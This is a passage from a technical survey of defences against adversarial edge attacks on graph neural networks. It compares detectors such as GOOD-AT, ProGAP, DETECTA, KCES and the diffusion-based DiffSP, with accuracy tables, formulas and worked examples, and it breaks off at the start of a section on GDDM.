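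ProGAP's experiments cover a wider range. The table shows classification accuracy for a detector trained on PGD edges in PubMed and applied to two other graphs, which attackers had changed at a rate of 50% before training. GraD, like PGD, is a gradient-based attack, while the Heuristic attack is based on the data distribution.

| Attack | Citeseer: GCN | Citeseer: ProGAP | Cora-ML: GCN | Cora-ML: ProGAP |
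|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 73.2% | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| Metattack | 41.2% | 69.7% | 38.9% | 77.3% |
| GraD | 38.3% | 68.7% | 29.8% | 75.9% |
| Heuristic | 53.0% | 69.5% | 66.8% | 77.5% |

ProGAP clearly also protects against attacks it was not trained on. It is harder to say how much of this protection comes from the detector, because ProGAP learns new prompts on each attacked graph and so adapts to each attack. The extra labels contribute little, since leaving them out lowered performance by less than one percentage point at a 25% attack rate.

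Results in *GPromptShield* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also uses prompts to protect a pretrained network, hint at a limit. The method adds a prompt to the nodes at both ends of each edge that a GOOD-AT detector flags, rather than removing the edge. It also adds prompts to low-degree nodes and to nodes unlike their neighbors. Without the detector's prompt, accuracy fell by an average of 2.0 points under Metattack but only 0.3 points under DICE, which adds random edges between classes. One explanation is that a detector trained on a gradient-based attack is more useful against other gradient-based attacks. But each average covers only four results, and the individual differences range from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 3.8.

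Song and colleagues also tuned their prompts under one attack and tested them under another, using Metattack, DICE, random edges and the Heuristic attack. Average accuracy was nearly the same whether the two attacks matched or differed on Cora (46.3% and 46.2%) and Citeseer (39.6% in both cases), but on Cora-ML it fell from 49.0% to 44.6% when they differed. Accuracy was low throughout because only a few nodes had labels.

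Image research has more systematic tests of this kind. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained a detector on each of eight attacks in turn and tested it on all of them. Training on FGSM, a simple gradient attack, gave an average accuracy of 99.8% on other gradient-based attacks. The same detector's macro-F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was only 84.4% on TIPIM, a different kind of attack. A detector trained on TIFGSM instead scored 98.1% on TIPIM. The choice of attack therefore matters for a defender who can simulate only one. A similar set of tests for edges would be useful, since GOOD-AT and ProGAP are both trained on PGD alone.

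#### Random edges as training examples

Simulated attacks may not be necessary. GPR-GAE, the method in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, trains on a graph with 1.5 random edges added for every genuine one, and learns to distinguish the random edges from the genuine ones. It then lowers the weight of suspicious edges in several small steps instead of deleting them. The paper compares it with GOOD-AT under PR-BCD attacks computed against an undefended GCN. The attack budget is a percentage of the edges around the test nodes.

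| Method | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, 25% | Citeseer, 50% | PubMed, clean | PubMed, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5% | 40.0% | 25.3% | 75.1% | 24.1% |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1% | 60.8% | 56.6% | 73.0% | 68.9% |
| GPR-GAE | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 72.0% |

GPR-GAE did better in every column without training on any attack. But the two models also differ in design, so this doesn't prove that random edges are better training examples. When the researchers replaced GPR-GAE's node encoder with an ordinary two-layer GCN, the model became much less robust. They also ran GOOD-AT with a threshold of 0.1, lower than any value Li and colleagues list. A low threshold makes the detectors remove more edges, which may explain part of GOOD-AT's loss on clean graphs. The fairest comparison would be to train the same model once on PGD's edges and once on random ones.

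#### What the simulated edges reveal about the attack

A defender can train on simulated edges without knowing the real attack, but the simulation still relies on assumptions about it. PGD searches for edges that raise a GCN's loss over many nodes at once. An attacker with a single target may choose different edges, and the tests above don't include that case.

The simulated attack rate also matters. Li and colleagues considered training attacks that change between 10% and 100% of the edges. At 100%, if PGD only adds edges, the detector trains on equal numbers of adversarial and genuine ones, so a score of 0.5 means an edge is equally typical of both groups. If a real attacker has added only one edge for every 100 genuine ones, an edge with that score has about a 1% chance of being adversarial. A defender who removed all such edges would lose about 100 genuine ones for each adversarial one.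 The ranking of the edges might still be good, but the right threshold depends on an attack rate the defender doesn't know.

### Attacks on a learned boundary

Li and colleagues expect a learned boundary to be harder to evade than a hand-chosen property, such as similar features or low rank. Song and colleagues repeat this argument. A detector that learns from adversarial edges can combine many properties, including ones nobody has named, so the attacker has no single rule to satisfy.

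One objection to trained detectors is that an attacker can optimize against them too, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors. *GraphRectify* (2026), which studies image detectors, therefore runs its final test with attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

Li and colleagues tested GOOD-AT against two attacks with full access to its detectors. The first runs PGD but, when sampling the final edges, discards any that a detector would flag and keeps sampling until it reaches the edge budget. The second adds the detectors' scores to PGD's objective as a penalty. The table gives classification accuracy on Cora.

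| Attack rate | GCN, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, ordinary PGD | GOOD-AT, discarding flagged edges | GOOD-AT, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78.3% | 84.3% | 82.6% | 82.9% |
| 9% | 72.2% | 82.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| 15% | 66.4% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 78.6% |

Even the more effective of the two attacks did much less damage than ordinary PGD does to an undefended GCN. However, GOOD-AT failed as a detector against the first attacker. Li and colleagues explain that these adversarial edges bypass the detectors, so GOOD-AT works like an ordinary GCN. Accuracy stayed fairly high because the attacker was limited to less harmful edges, but a defender would have learned almost nothing about which edges were false.

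A better attack could probably do more damage. The first attacker plans the attack as if there were no detectors, then discards the edges they flag. It would be better to exclude those edges from the start and optimize over the rest. The second attacker accounts for the detectors while planning but did less damage, which suggests that its search was far from optimal. The results also vary between experiments. In the test of ensemble size, GOOD-AT with 20 detectors reached only 76.8% against ordinary PGD at a 15% attack rate, almost the same as the adaptive result here.

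#### Is there a trade-off between damage and detection?

From these results, Li and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that in general the more an attack's edges differ from genuine ones, the more harm they do and the easier they are to detect. An attacker facing an ideal detector would therefore have to trade off doing harm against avoiding detection.

Li and colleagues' study of poisoning offers some support. When Metattack changed 5% of Cora's edges, 99% of the changed edges touched a training node, compared with 19% of the clean edges. A defender could therefore rule out most of the clean edges just by checking which nodes had labels. When the researchers made Metattack spread its changes evenly, this clue disappeared, but the attack also became weaker. At a 20% attack rate, the GCN's accuracy was 66.8% instead of 60.3%.

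*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* reports mixed evidence on whether evading a detector weakens an attack. On one model, evading the detector reduced the attack's success rate from 37% to 1%. On another, an attack that matched the distribution of normal inputs succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary attack, and lowered the AUC of two detectors to 0.60 and 0.54. Only a broader density test still detected it. The trade-off between evasion and success thus depends on the detector, and a real detector may be far from ideal.

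There is also reason to expect harmful edges that look genuine. Some genuine citations join papers of different classes, and a detector that keeps them must also accept new edges that look like them. An attacker needs to imitate only these citations, not the full mix of genuine edges, most of which lie within a class.

#### Adaptive tests of the newer methods

The threat model in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* gives the attacker access to the detector, the prompts and the classifier. Under what the paper calls adaptive evasion attacks, ProGAP reached 71.5% on Cora and 66.0% on Citeseer, compared with 59.0% and 45.4% for an undefended GCN. The results for poisoning were slightly higher. However, the paper describes these attacks as "targeting classical defenses". If they were optimized against those defenses and not against ProGAP, the results show only how well ProGAP withstands transfer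 attacks, not how well it withstands the stronger attacker in the threat model.

GPromptShield has the same gap, because none of the attacks in its adaptive tests was designed against its detector. The tests use graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues built to defeat SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN. Even so, the version with the detector did worse than a simpler one that learns from the predictions of a network that doesn't use edges. With ten labeled nodes per class, the simpler version was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, averaging 64.9% against 52.9%.

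Both methods also rely on hand-chosen properties, which learning was supposed to replace. After Metattack changed 25% of Cora's edges, removing cosine similarity lowered ProGAP's accuracy from 77.4% to 65.7%, while removing the learned score instead lowered it to 62.8%. In GPromptShield, removing the similarity prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points, about twice as much as removing the detector's prompt. An attacker who knows the defense could therefore start with the approach that worked against Jaccard-GCN and look for harmful edges between similar nodes.

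GPR-GAE has been tested more directly. It changes the weights of edges instead of deleting them, as GOOD-AT does, so an attacker's gradients aren't blocked and can be followed through the purifier and the classifier together. Its designers ran PR-BCD this way, using the most damaging of eight loss functions they tried. With a 50% budget on Cora, a GCN behind GPR-GAE kept 61.3% accuracy, compared with 29.3% for an undefended GCN under the same kind of attack. The defended GCN was still 18 points less accurate than on the clean graph. The designers could not run this test on their largest graph because gradients through the purifier take too much memory.

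## Looking for damage to the classifier instead of unlikely edges

The detectors described so far judge whether an edge fits the graph. But an attacker wants to change the classifier's predictions, and the edges that change them aren't necessarily the unlikely ones. A defender can instead check the classifier's output for signs of damage.

The first methods of this kind, from 2019 to 2022, look for attacked nodes rather than edges, and their tests used attackers who ignored the detector. A more recent method, Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization (KCES), scores edges.

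### Disagreement among neighbors

In a homophilous graph, a GCN usually gives connected nodes similar class probabilities. Zhang, Khan and Coates (2019), in *Comparing and Detecting Adversarial Attacks for Graph Deep Learning*, expected Nettack to disturb this pattern around its target. If $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities for node $i$, they calculate

$$\text{prox}_1(i) = \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \in \Gamma(i)} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p_j), \qquad \text{prox}_2(i) = \frac{1}{d_i(d_i-1)}\sum_{\substack{j,k \in \Gamma(i)\\ j \neq k}} D_{\text{KL}}(p_j \,\|\, p_k)$$

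Here $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln(p_c/q_c)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The first statistic compares the node with its neighbors, and the second compares the neighbors with each other.

Suppose there are two classes, and the target has three genuine neighbors with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and three false ones with (0.1, 0.9). The divergence between the two groups is 1.76. Of the 30 ordered pairs of neighbors, 18 cross between the groups, so $\text{prox}_2$ is 1.05, up from zero before the attack. An ordinary node with five neighbors in one class and one in the other would get 0.59.

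To set a threshold, the defender takes the logarithm of each statistic for nodes known to be untouched, fits a bell curve to the results, and chooses a false alarm rate. If the logarithms have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a 10% rate gives a threshold of 0.70, which would flag the target in the example but not the ordinary node. The detector flags a node if either statistic exceeds its threshold, so if each has a 10% false alarm rate, the combined rate can be as high as 20%.

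With false alarms below 15%, the test found 79.5% of Nettack's targets on Cora, 88.5% on Citeseer and 77.5% on Polblogs, a network of links between political blogs. That is a good result for such a simple test, but a defender looking for one attacked paper among Cora's 2,708 could still get about 400 false alarms. Against Metattack, the AUC was only 0.61 to 0.73 on Cora and Citeseer. (Here the AUC compares attacked nodes with normal ones, not edges.)

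Zhang, Regol and colleagues (2021), in *Detection and Defense of Topological Adversarial Attacks on Graphs*, developed this into two tests. One is again a threshold for single nodes, now based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence of a neighborhood. For $n$ distributions, its standard definition is

$$\text{JSD}(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \mathcal{H}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} p_j\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \mathcal{H}(p_j), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

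This is 0.37 for the target's six neighbors. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays bounded when one neighbor's predicted probability for a class is close to zero, so a single overconfident prediction cannot dominate the result.

The other test asks whether an attacker has corrupted a given group of nodes. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of observations are:

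$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[k(x,x')\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(y,y')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,y)\right]$$

The function $k$ measures similarity, $x$ and $x'$ come from one set, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the other. The result is near zero if both sets follow the same distribution. Pooling many nodes can reveal a change too small to detect in any single node, but the defender has to choose the group first. Zhang, Regol and colleagues also applied their detection method to a network of Bitcoin transactions.

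### Two groups pulling in different directions

In *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe an attacked node as one whose genuine neighbors push the prediction toward its original class while its false neighbors push it toward the class the attacker wants. Their detector, DETECTA, measures how far apart the two groups are.

It first trains Nettack's surrogate, $\text{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$, on the attacked graph. Because this network averages over neighbors twice, its outputs blur the difference between the groups. DETECTA therefore goes back to $Z = XW$, the class scores before averaging, and gives each neighbor a new description based on its own surroundings. For a neighbor $u$ with predicted class $c$, the contribution of a node $w$ next to it is

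$$e(u,w) = \hat{A}_{uu}\hat{A}_{uw}Z_{wc} + \hat{A}_{uw}(\hat{A}Z)_{wc}$$

DETECTA turns these contributions into probabilities and takes ten random walks of three steps from $u$, which mostly visit nodes that support its predicted class. If a walk visits $v_1, v_2, v_3$, the new description is

$$R_u = \text{softmax}(Z_u) + \sum_{i=1}^{3} 0.8^i\, \text{softmax}(Z_{v_i})$$

averaged over the ten walks. The score of a node is then the variance of its neighbors' descriptions along the direction in which they vary most, called the first principal component. An attack that pushes toward one class should add most of its variance in that direction. If we use the class probabilities from the earlier example as the descriptions, the target's score is 0.32 and the ordinary node's is 0.18.

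A second version replaces the variance with the largest eigenvalue of a similarity matrix, whose entries are $\exp(-0.01\lVert R_i - R_j\rVert^2)$ for each pair of neighbors. It had some of the best results, but it may not measure conflict among the neighbors at all. With the published settings, no entry can be below 0.84, so a node with $n$ neighbors scores between $0.84n$ and $n$. The score is therefore almost the same as the node's degree, and it falls slightly when the neighbors split into two groups. In the experiments, targeted attacks had a budget equal to the target's degree, so an attacker who only added edges would double that degree. Ranking the nodes by degree might have worked about as well, but the comparison did not include that baseline.

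The table gives the mean AUC over Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed in the experiments by Xu, Yao and colleagues. FGA and IG-JSMA are gradient-based attacks on single nodes. DICE and Metattack changed 5% of the edges, and every node whose edges changed counted as attacked.

| Attack | 2019 test | 2021 test | DETECTA, variance | DETECTA, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
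| FGA | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DICE | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Metattack | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Nettack, indirect | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The variance version is better evidence for the two-group idea, and it clearly detects Metattack better than the earlier tests do. No method does well against the indirect attack, which leaves the target's own edges unchanged. Which version of DETECTA works better also depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know.

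### From the attacked node to the false edges

In a direct attack, finding the attacked node narrows the search to that node's edges but does not show which of them are false. EDoG's class features have the same limitation. $\text{prox}_2$ and DETECTA's variance stay the same if the genuine and false groups are swapped, so neither can show which group is false.

After a successful attack, comparing the target with each neighbor can flag the genuine edges instead of the false ones, because the target's new prediction agrees with its false neighbors. The defender needs evidence that the attack hasn't changed, such as the target's own features. An optional step in DETECTA could help by comparing the surrogate's prediction for a node with and without its edges. If the surrogate predicts statistics from a paper's words alone but biology once its edges are included, the edges to biology papers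 are worth checking.

*FocusedCleaner* (Zhu, Tong and colleagues, 2022) uses node detection to narrow the search. It flags nodes that look attacked and considers only the edges that touch them. It then removes the edge whose removal is expected to most improve the classifier's loss, calculated only over nodes that look normal, and repeats the process.

A defender who looks only for changes that repair the classifier can miss the adversarial edges, as Zhu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments. They tested GASOLINE, an existing method that adds and deletes edges to improve accuracy, on a Cora graph attacked by Metattack. Accuracy after the repair was 62.3%, but GASOLINE had removed none of the adversarial edges because it tended to add edges instead. When they allowed it only to delete edges, accuracy rose to 74.1%. The removed edges and the adversarial edges had a Jaccard similarity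 of 27.7%, which means that about 43% of the removed edges were adversarial if the method removed as many edges as the attacker had added.

### Graph kernel complexity

In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) score an edge by its effect on a quantity that appears in a bound on the classifier's error. Calculating this quantity doesn't require training a classifier.

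The method averages each node's features over its neighbors once, as a GCN layer does, and scales the result to length 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the results for nodes $i$ and $j$, the Gram matrix $H$ has the entries

$$H_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\arccos s_{ij}}{\pi}\right)$$

This measures how similar two nodes look to an extremely wide neural network with random initial weights. It is 1/2 for identical nodes and 0 for nodes with nothing in common. With a number $y_i$ for each node's label, graph kernel complexity is

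$$\text{GKC}(H,y) = \frac{2\,y^{\top}H^{-1}y}{N}$$

The complexity is high when similar nodes have different labels. For example, if there are two nodes and $s_{12} = 0.9$, then $H_{12} = 0.385$. The complexity is 2.3 if both labels are 1, but 17.5 if one is 1 and the other is −1. If the nodes have nothing in common, it is 4 whether or not their labels match.

The bound applies to a network that has been trained for long enough by gradient descent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected error on new data satisfies

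$$L_{\text{test}} \le \sqrt{\text{GKC}(H,y)} + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(N/(\lambda_0\delta)\right)}{N}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a positive lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. For a large graph the last term is small, so a lower complexity gives a better guarantee.

### The score of an edge

To score the edge between $u$ and $v$, KCES removes it, recalculates the Gram matrix, and records how much the complexity changes:

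$$\text{KC}(u,v) = \left|\,\text{GKC}(H,\hat{y}) - \text{GKC}(H_{-uv},\hat{y})\,\right|$$

Most true labels are unknown, so $\hat{y}$ comes from K-means, which groups nodes with similar averaged features. KCES then removes a chosen share of the edges, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

Jia and colleagues connect the score to the classifier's error by applying the bound to the graph without the edge. If the complexity is $b$ before removal and $a$ afterwards, then $a \le b + |a-b|$, and therefore

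$$\sqrt{a} \le \sqrt{b + |a-b|} \le \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{|a-b|} = \sqrt{\text{GKC}(H,y)} + \sqrt{\text{KC}(u,v)}$$

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't justify removing high-scoring edges, because it limits the error after removal, and that limit rises with the score. Suppose the complexity is 1.00, removing edge $a$ would lower it to 0.64, and removing edge $b$ would raise it to 1.36. Both edges score 0.36 because the score uses the absolute value of the change, so the inequality gives both a limit of 1.6. Applying the original bound directly gives 0.8 for $a$ and 1.17 for $b$, so a defender who trusted the bound would remove only $a$.

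*KCES* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, argued that adversarial edges should have high scores because they are harmful in theory. The more careful 2026 paper states that the score has no direction and that high-scoring edges in a clean graph are not necessarily harmful. It now justifies removing them on empirical grounds, because attacks tend to add influential edges between nodes that don't belong together.

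The bound also describes a different network from the one in the experiments. Its companion result on training error requires a width that grows with $N^7$, about $10^{24}$ for Cora, while the GCN has 16 hidden units. The proof uses a theorem that assumes independent inputs, but averaged features are not independent, since two papers with a common neighbor both include that neighbor's words in their averages. The bound also uses true labels, whereas KCES uses clusters. Even without these gaps, a bound on error could not identify who added an edge. The formula is best seen as a way to find influential edges, and its usefulness has to be judged from the tests.

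### What the experiments show

The table gives classification accuracy as a percentage, first for an undefended GCN and then for a GCN defended with KCES. MinMax is the poisoning version of PGD. Nettack attacked nodes with more than ten edges, and the other attacks could change up to 25% of all edges. The Flickr graph has about 240,000 edges.

| Graph | No attack | Random | Nettack | DICE | MinMax | Metattack |
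|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 95.7 → 96.0 | 81.3 → 89.5 | 92.6 → 96.5 | 71.5 → 93.0 | 70.1 → 94.2 | 63.1 → 82.7 |
| Cora | 83.7 → 84.0 | 77.6 → 79.7 | 57.8 → 82.2 | 76.2 → 82.6 | 60.7 → 78.4 | 53.1 → 83.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.5 → 73.0 | 70.4 → 72.8 | 52.4 → 76.1 | 67.7 → 72.5 | 66.3 → 72.8 | 57.6 → 71.9 |
| Pubmed | 85.7 → 86.2 | 84.1 → 85.8 | 66.7 → 86.2 | 81.7 → 85.7 | 55.7 → 85.6 | 46.1 → 86.5 |
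| Flickr | 56.2 → 76.3 | 62.8 → 76.7 | 38.8 → 73.5 | 51.7 → 73.7 | 14.6 → 76.9 | 36.9 → 76.6 |

KCES had the highest accuracy of the 11 methods in 23 of the 25 attacked cases, but its lead over Jaccard-GCN was often small. Under Metattack, Jaccard-GCN was close behind on Pubmed (84.2%) and Flickr (74.9%), though well behind on Cora (75.3%). KCES stood out more on Polblogs, where similarity filters don't apply. Under MinMax, it reached 94.2% there, compared with 82.1% for the next best method.

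These figures measure the classifier's accuracy, not how well the method detects adversarial edges. The difference matters because the method can remove many genuine edges. In one test, the 2025 version removed 25% of Cora's edges and 75% of Pubmed's. Pubmed has 44,325 edges. If an attacker had added 25% more, removing 75% of the total would delete about 41,600 edges, of which at most 11,100 could be adversarial. Even if the method caught every adversarial edge, it would also remove at least 30,000 genuine ones, more than two-thirds of the original graph.

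KCES raises accuracy on Flickr by 20 points even without an attack. Many of that graph's genuine edges must therefore hinder the GCN. A network that ignores the edges would have been a useful comparison, but the baselines don't include one.

In two other experiments on Cora and Pubmed, Metattack shifted the distribution of edge scores upward, and removing high-scoring edges brought it closer to that of the clean graph. But this comparison pools all the edges in each graph, and adding false edges can change the scores of genuine ones. The shift therefore does not prove that the false edges are the ones with high scores.

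In the other experiment, Jia and colleagues removed the highest-scoring edges, the lowest-scoring edges or random edges from attacked graphs. Accuracy was best after removing the highest-scoring edges and worst after removing the lowest-scoring ones, which is good evidence that the classifier doesn't need the high-scoring edges. To show that the score identifies the attacker's edges, they would need to report an AUC or the share of removed edges that were adversarial.

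#### Cost on large graphs

KCES works on a small subgraph around each edge and updates the inverse of the Gram matrix, because recalculating and inverting the whole matrix for every edge would be impractical. The time therefore grows roughly with the number of edges. On Pubmed, scoring the edges and training a GCN took 6.4 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for the GCN alone and more than two hours for ProGNN. Memory use was 4% higher than for the GCN alone.

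KCES also ran on Ogbn-Arxiv, a citation network with more than a million edges, where ProGNN ran out of memory. KCES was the most accurate defense in that test, but its accuracy still fell from 69.3% on the clean graph to 58.6% after the PRBCD attack changed 10% of the edges.

#### Attackers who know the score

None of the attacks was designed to evade KCES. An attacker could try the approach that defeated Jaccard-GCN and choose only from edges that would get low scores. KCES has no trained weights to keep secret, so anyone with the graph and its features can calculate the scores, though K-means adds some randomness. Choosing only low-scoring edges might reduce the damage an attacker can do, but the published results don't show by how much.

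### When the evidence is misleading

An unattacked paper that applies statistics to biology may have three neighbors in each field. Its $\text{prox}_2$ of 1.05 and its variance are then both the same as the attacked target's. Such papers sit on the boundary between two classes, where a classifier is also easiest to mislead. A defender who flags every divided neighborhood will therefore wrongly flag many legitimate papers, but raising the threshold means missing attacks that add only one or two edges.

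This problem is widespread in graphs with low homophily. On Chameleon, only about a quarter of edges join nodes of the same class, so most neighborhoods are already divided and a few false edges would hardly stand out. All four graphs in DETECTA's tests are citation networks with high homophily. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that KCES may help less on graphs with low homophily, since its clusters come from features averaged over neighbors.

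The node detectors may also miss an attack because they rely on a classifier trained on the attacked graph, and Metattack does most of its damage through training. If it makes the classifier assign a node and all its neighbors the same wrong class, the neighborhood looks consistent. The thresholds have a similar weakness, because fitting them to nodes already under attack makes disagreement look normal. A defender could reduce this risk by using a network that ignores the edges, but its predictions would be less accurate.

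KCES avoids relying on a poisoned classifier, but its inputs are still poisoned. It forms its clusters after averaging over the attacked edges, so a false edge can pull its two ends into the same cluster and hide the conflict that would be used to detect it. The choice of clustering seems to matter little against Metattack. With between 2 and 30 clusters, accuracy stayed between 79.9% and 81.3% on Cora and between 70.8% and 71.5% on Citeseer. But Metattack does not target the clusters, and an attacker who knew about KCES could.

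## Diffusion models that rebuild the graph

The methods described so far score the edges or nodes of an attacked graph, and many then remove those that look suspicious. A diffusion model can instead rebuild the graph. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, are trained on clean examples to which random noise is added in small steps, and they learn to reverse those steps. A defender can add noise to an attacked graph, hoping to erase the attacker's changes, and then use the model to reconstruct a clean graph.

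### What noise does to an edge

An image model can change a pixel slightly, but an edge is either present or absent. Graph models therefore add and remove whole edges at random. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, use the rule

$$\Pr\left(A^{(t)}_{uv}=1\right) = \bar{\alpha}_t A_{uv} + (1-\bar{\alpha}_t)\,m$$

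Here $A^{(t)}$ is the graph after $t$ steps, $m$ is the share of node pairs that have an edge, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from about 1 to 0. A pair keeps its original state with probability $\bar{\alpha}_t$ and otherwise gets a new one at random.

On Cora, $m$ is about 0.15%. Suppose an attacker has linked a statistics paper to a biology paper, and the defender adds noise until $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.5. The false edge and every genuine citation then each have an almost 50% chance of disappearing. The noisy graph still has about 5,400 edges, half of them random.

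A neural network then estimates which edges were in the original graph. Because it trained on clean graphs with random edges mixed in, it has learned to tell genuine edges from random ones, much as LEO does. The false edge resembles a random one, so the network will probably leave it out of the rebuilt graph, whether or not the noise had already removed it.

Restoring the genuine citations is harder, because the network has to find the about 2,700 that the noise erased among 3.66 million unconnected pairs. It may add plausible citations instead of the real ones, and it will probably lose a genuine citation between statistics and biology. Using less noise would preserve more genuine edges, but also more false ones.

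### DiffSP

DiffSP, the method that Luo and colleagues developed, tries to avoid this trade-off by adding more noise where the graph looks abnormal. It measures abnormality by local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how fast the number of nearby points grows with distance. If points lie along a line, doubling the distance doubles their number, and if they lie on a flat surface, it quadruples it. Luo and colleagues expect an attack to push a node away from the pattern that normal nodes form, which raises its LID. The estimate for node $i$ is

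$$\Gamma_i = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

where $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest node. DiffSP measures these distances in the last hidden layer of the classifier, so the nearest nodes need not share an edge with node $i$. If the four nearest nodes are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, so that nothing is close, it is 12.5.

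An edge's score is the product $\Lambda_{uv} = \Gamma_u\Gamma_v$, which the method's proof assumes is between 0 and 1. DiffSP multiplies the ratio of noise to signal, $(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)/\bar{\alpha}_t$, by this score. At $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.5$, an edge with a score of 0.9 has a 53% probability of keeping its original state, compared with 91% for an edge with a score of 0.1.

Training a network to reverse this uneven noise would require attacked graphs. Luo and colleagues avoid this by showing that adding less noise to an edge is equivalent to stopping the ordinary noising process earlier for that edge. They train with uniform noise, and when rebuilding the graph, they leave each edge unchanged until the noise falls to that edge's level.

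The score has the same weakness as EDoG's outlier detector. All of a target's edges share the factor $\Gamma_t$, so if the target looks abnormal, DiffSP adds extra noise to its genuine edges as well as its false ones.

#### Keeping the rebuilt graph close to the original

Rebuilding involves random draws, so the result can be a plausible graph that differs from the original. DiffSP therefore steers each step toward the attacked graph $G'$, on the assumption that the attacker changed only a few edges. It tries to increase the transfer entropy

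$$I\left(\hat{G}^{(t-1)};\, G' \mid \hat{G}^{(t)}\right) = \mathcal{H}\left(\hat{G}^{(t-1)} \mid \hat{G}^{(t)}\right) - \mathcal{H}\left(\hat{G}^{(t-1)} \mid \hat{G}^{(t)}, G'\right)$$

where $\hat{G}^{(t)}$ is the partly rebuilt graph with $t$ steps to go and $\mathcal{H}$ measures uncertainty. The value is high when knowing the attacked graph makes the next step much easier to predict. DiffSP estimates $\mathcal{H}$ from the similarities between node representations. For a single graph, the estimate is 0 if all $n$ nodes are identical and $\ln n$ if they have nothing in common.

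Guiding the model too strongly brings the attack back, and accuracy fell when Luo and colleagues set the guidance strength very high. The published formulas leave some doubt about what the method computes. One adds the gradient of the transfer entropy and the next subtracts it, and the derivation divides entropies where the standard definition of conditional entropy subtracts them. The experiments are better evidence for the guidance, because accuracy was lower without it.

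#### Results

Luo and colleagues tested only evasion attacks. The table gives node classification accuracy as a percentage, first for an undefended GCN and then for DiffSP. Nettack could change five edges per target. PR-BCD, GR-BCD and MinMax could each change 10% of all edges, DICE 20%, and the random attack 30%.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 55.6 → 75.1 | 45.1 → 64.4 | 73.7 → 90.2 |
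| GR-BCD | 66.3 → 76.8 | 50.6 → 65.6 | 71.3 → 92.8 |
| Nettack | 49.3 → 77.8 | 60.8 → 78.8 | 74.8 → 84.6 |
| MinMax | 59.9 → 75.0 | 52.1 → 61.6 | 87.0 → 89.5 |
| DICE | 69.6 → 76.0 | 57.5 → 65.4 | 76.5 → 88.9 |
| Random | 70.4 → 77.6 | 56.2 → 66.8 | 83.2 → 92.6 |

DiffSP had the best average accuracy on every graph, but it had almost no lead against weaker attacks. With random edges on Cora, for example, the next best defense reached 77.5%. On Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, DiffSP did slightly worse than the undefended GCN under DICE (83.5% against 84.6%) and random edges (84.6% against 85.4%). Luo and colleagues explain that these attacks add many edges that look plausible. In detection too, a defender who doesn't know the attack can't assume that false edges will look odd.

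They also tested graph classification, which means labeling a whole graph. In one dataset, each graph shows which actors have worked together, and the label is the film genre. After PR-BCD changed 20% of the edges, DiffSP was 74.1% accurate and a GCN was 50.9% accurate. A version of DiffSP trained on a related film dataset reached 73.9%.

#### How much DiffSP has to know

DiffSP depends on some assumptions about the attack, although Luo and colleagues call it "prior-free", meaning free of assumptions about the dataset or the attack. The LID score depends on attacked nodes looking unusual to the classifier, and the guidance depends on the attack being small. But DiffSP doesn't train on simulated attacks, and it has no fixed rule that connected nodes must be similar or that the graph must have low rank.

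DiffSP's need for clean training data is a bigger limitation. In the node classification tests, it trained on a clean copy of the graph that the attacker later changed. As with GOOD-AT, a defender who had that copy wouldn't need the method. The film experiments are more realistic because the defender has clean examples of similar graphs but no clean copy of the one under attack.

None of the attacks in these tests accounted for DiffSP. An attacker who knew about it could look for harmful edges between nodes with low LID, which would receive little noise. The random draws would make the effect of each edge harder to predict, but the attacker could average over several runs.

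### Graph Defense Diffusion Model

*Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GDDM, a method first released in January 2025. GDDM also trains on a clean graph, but its noise only removes edges. The forward process ends with an empty graph, and the reverse process puts edges back.

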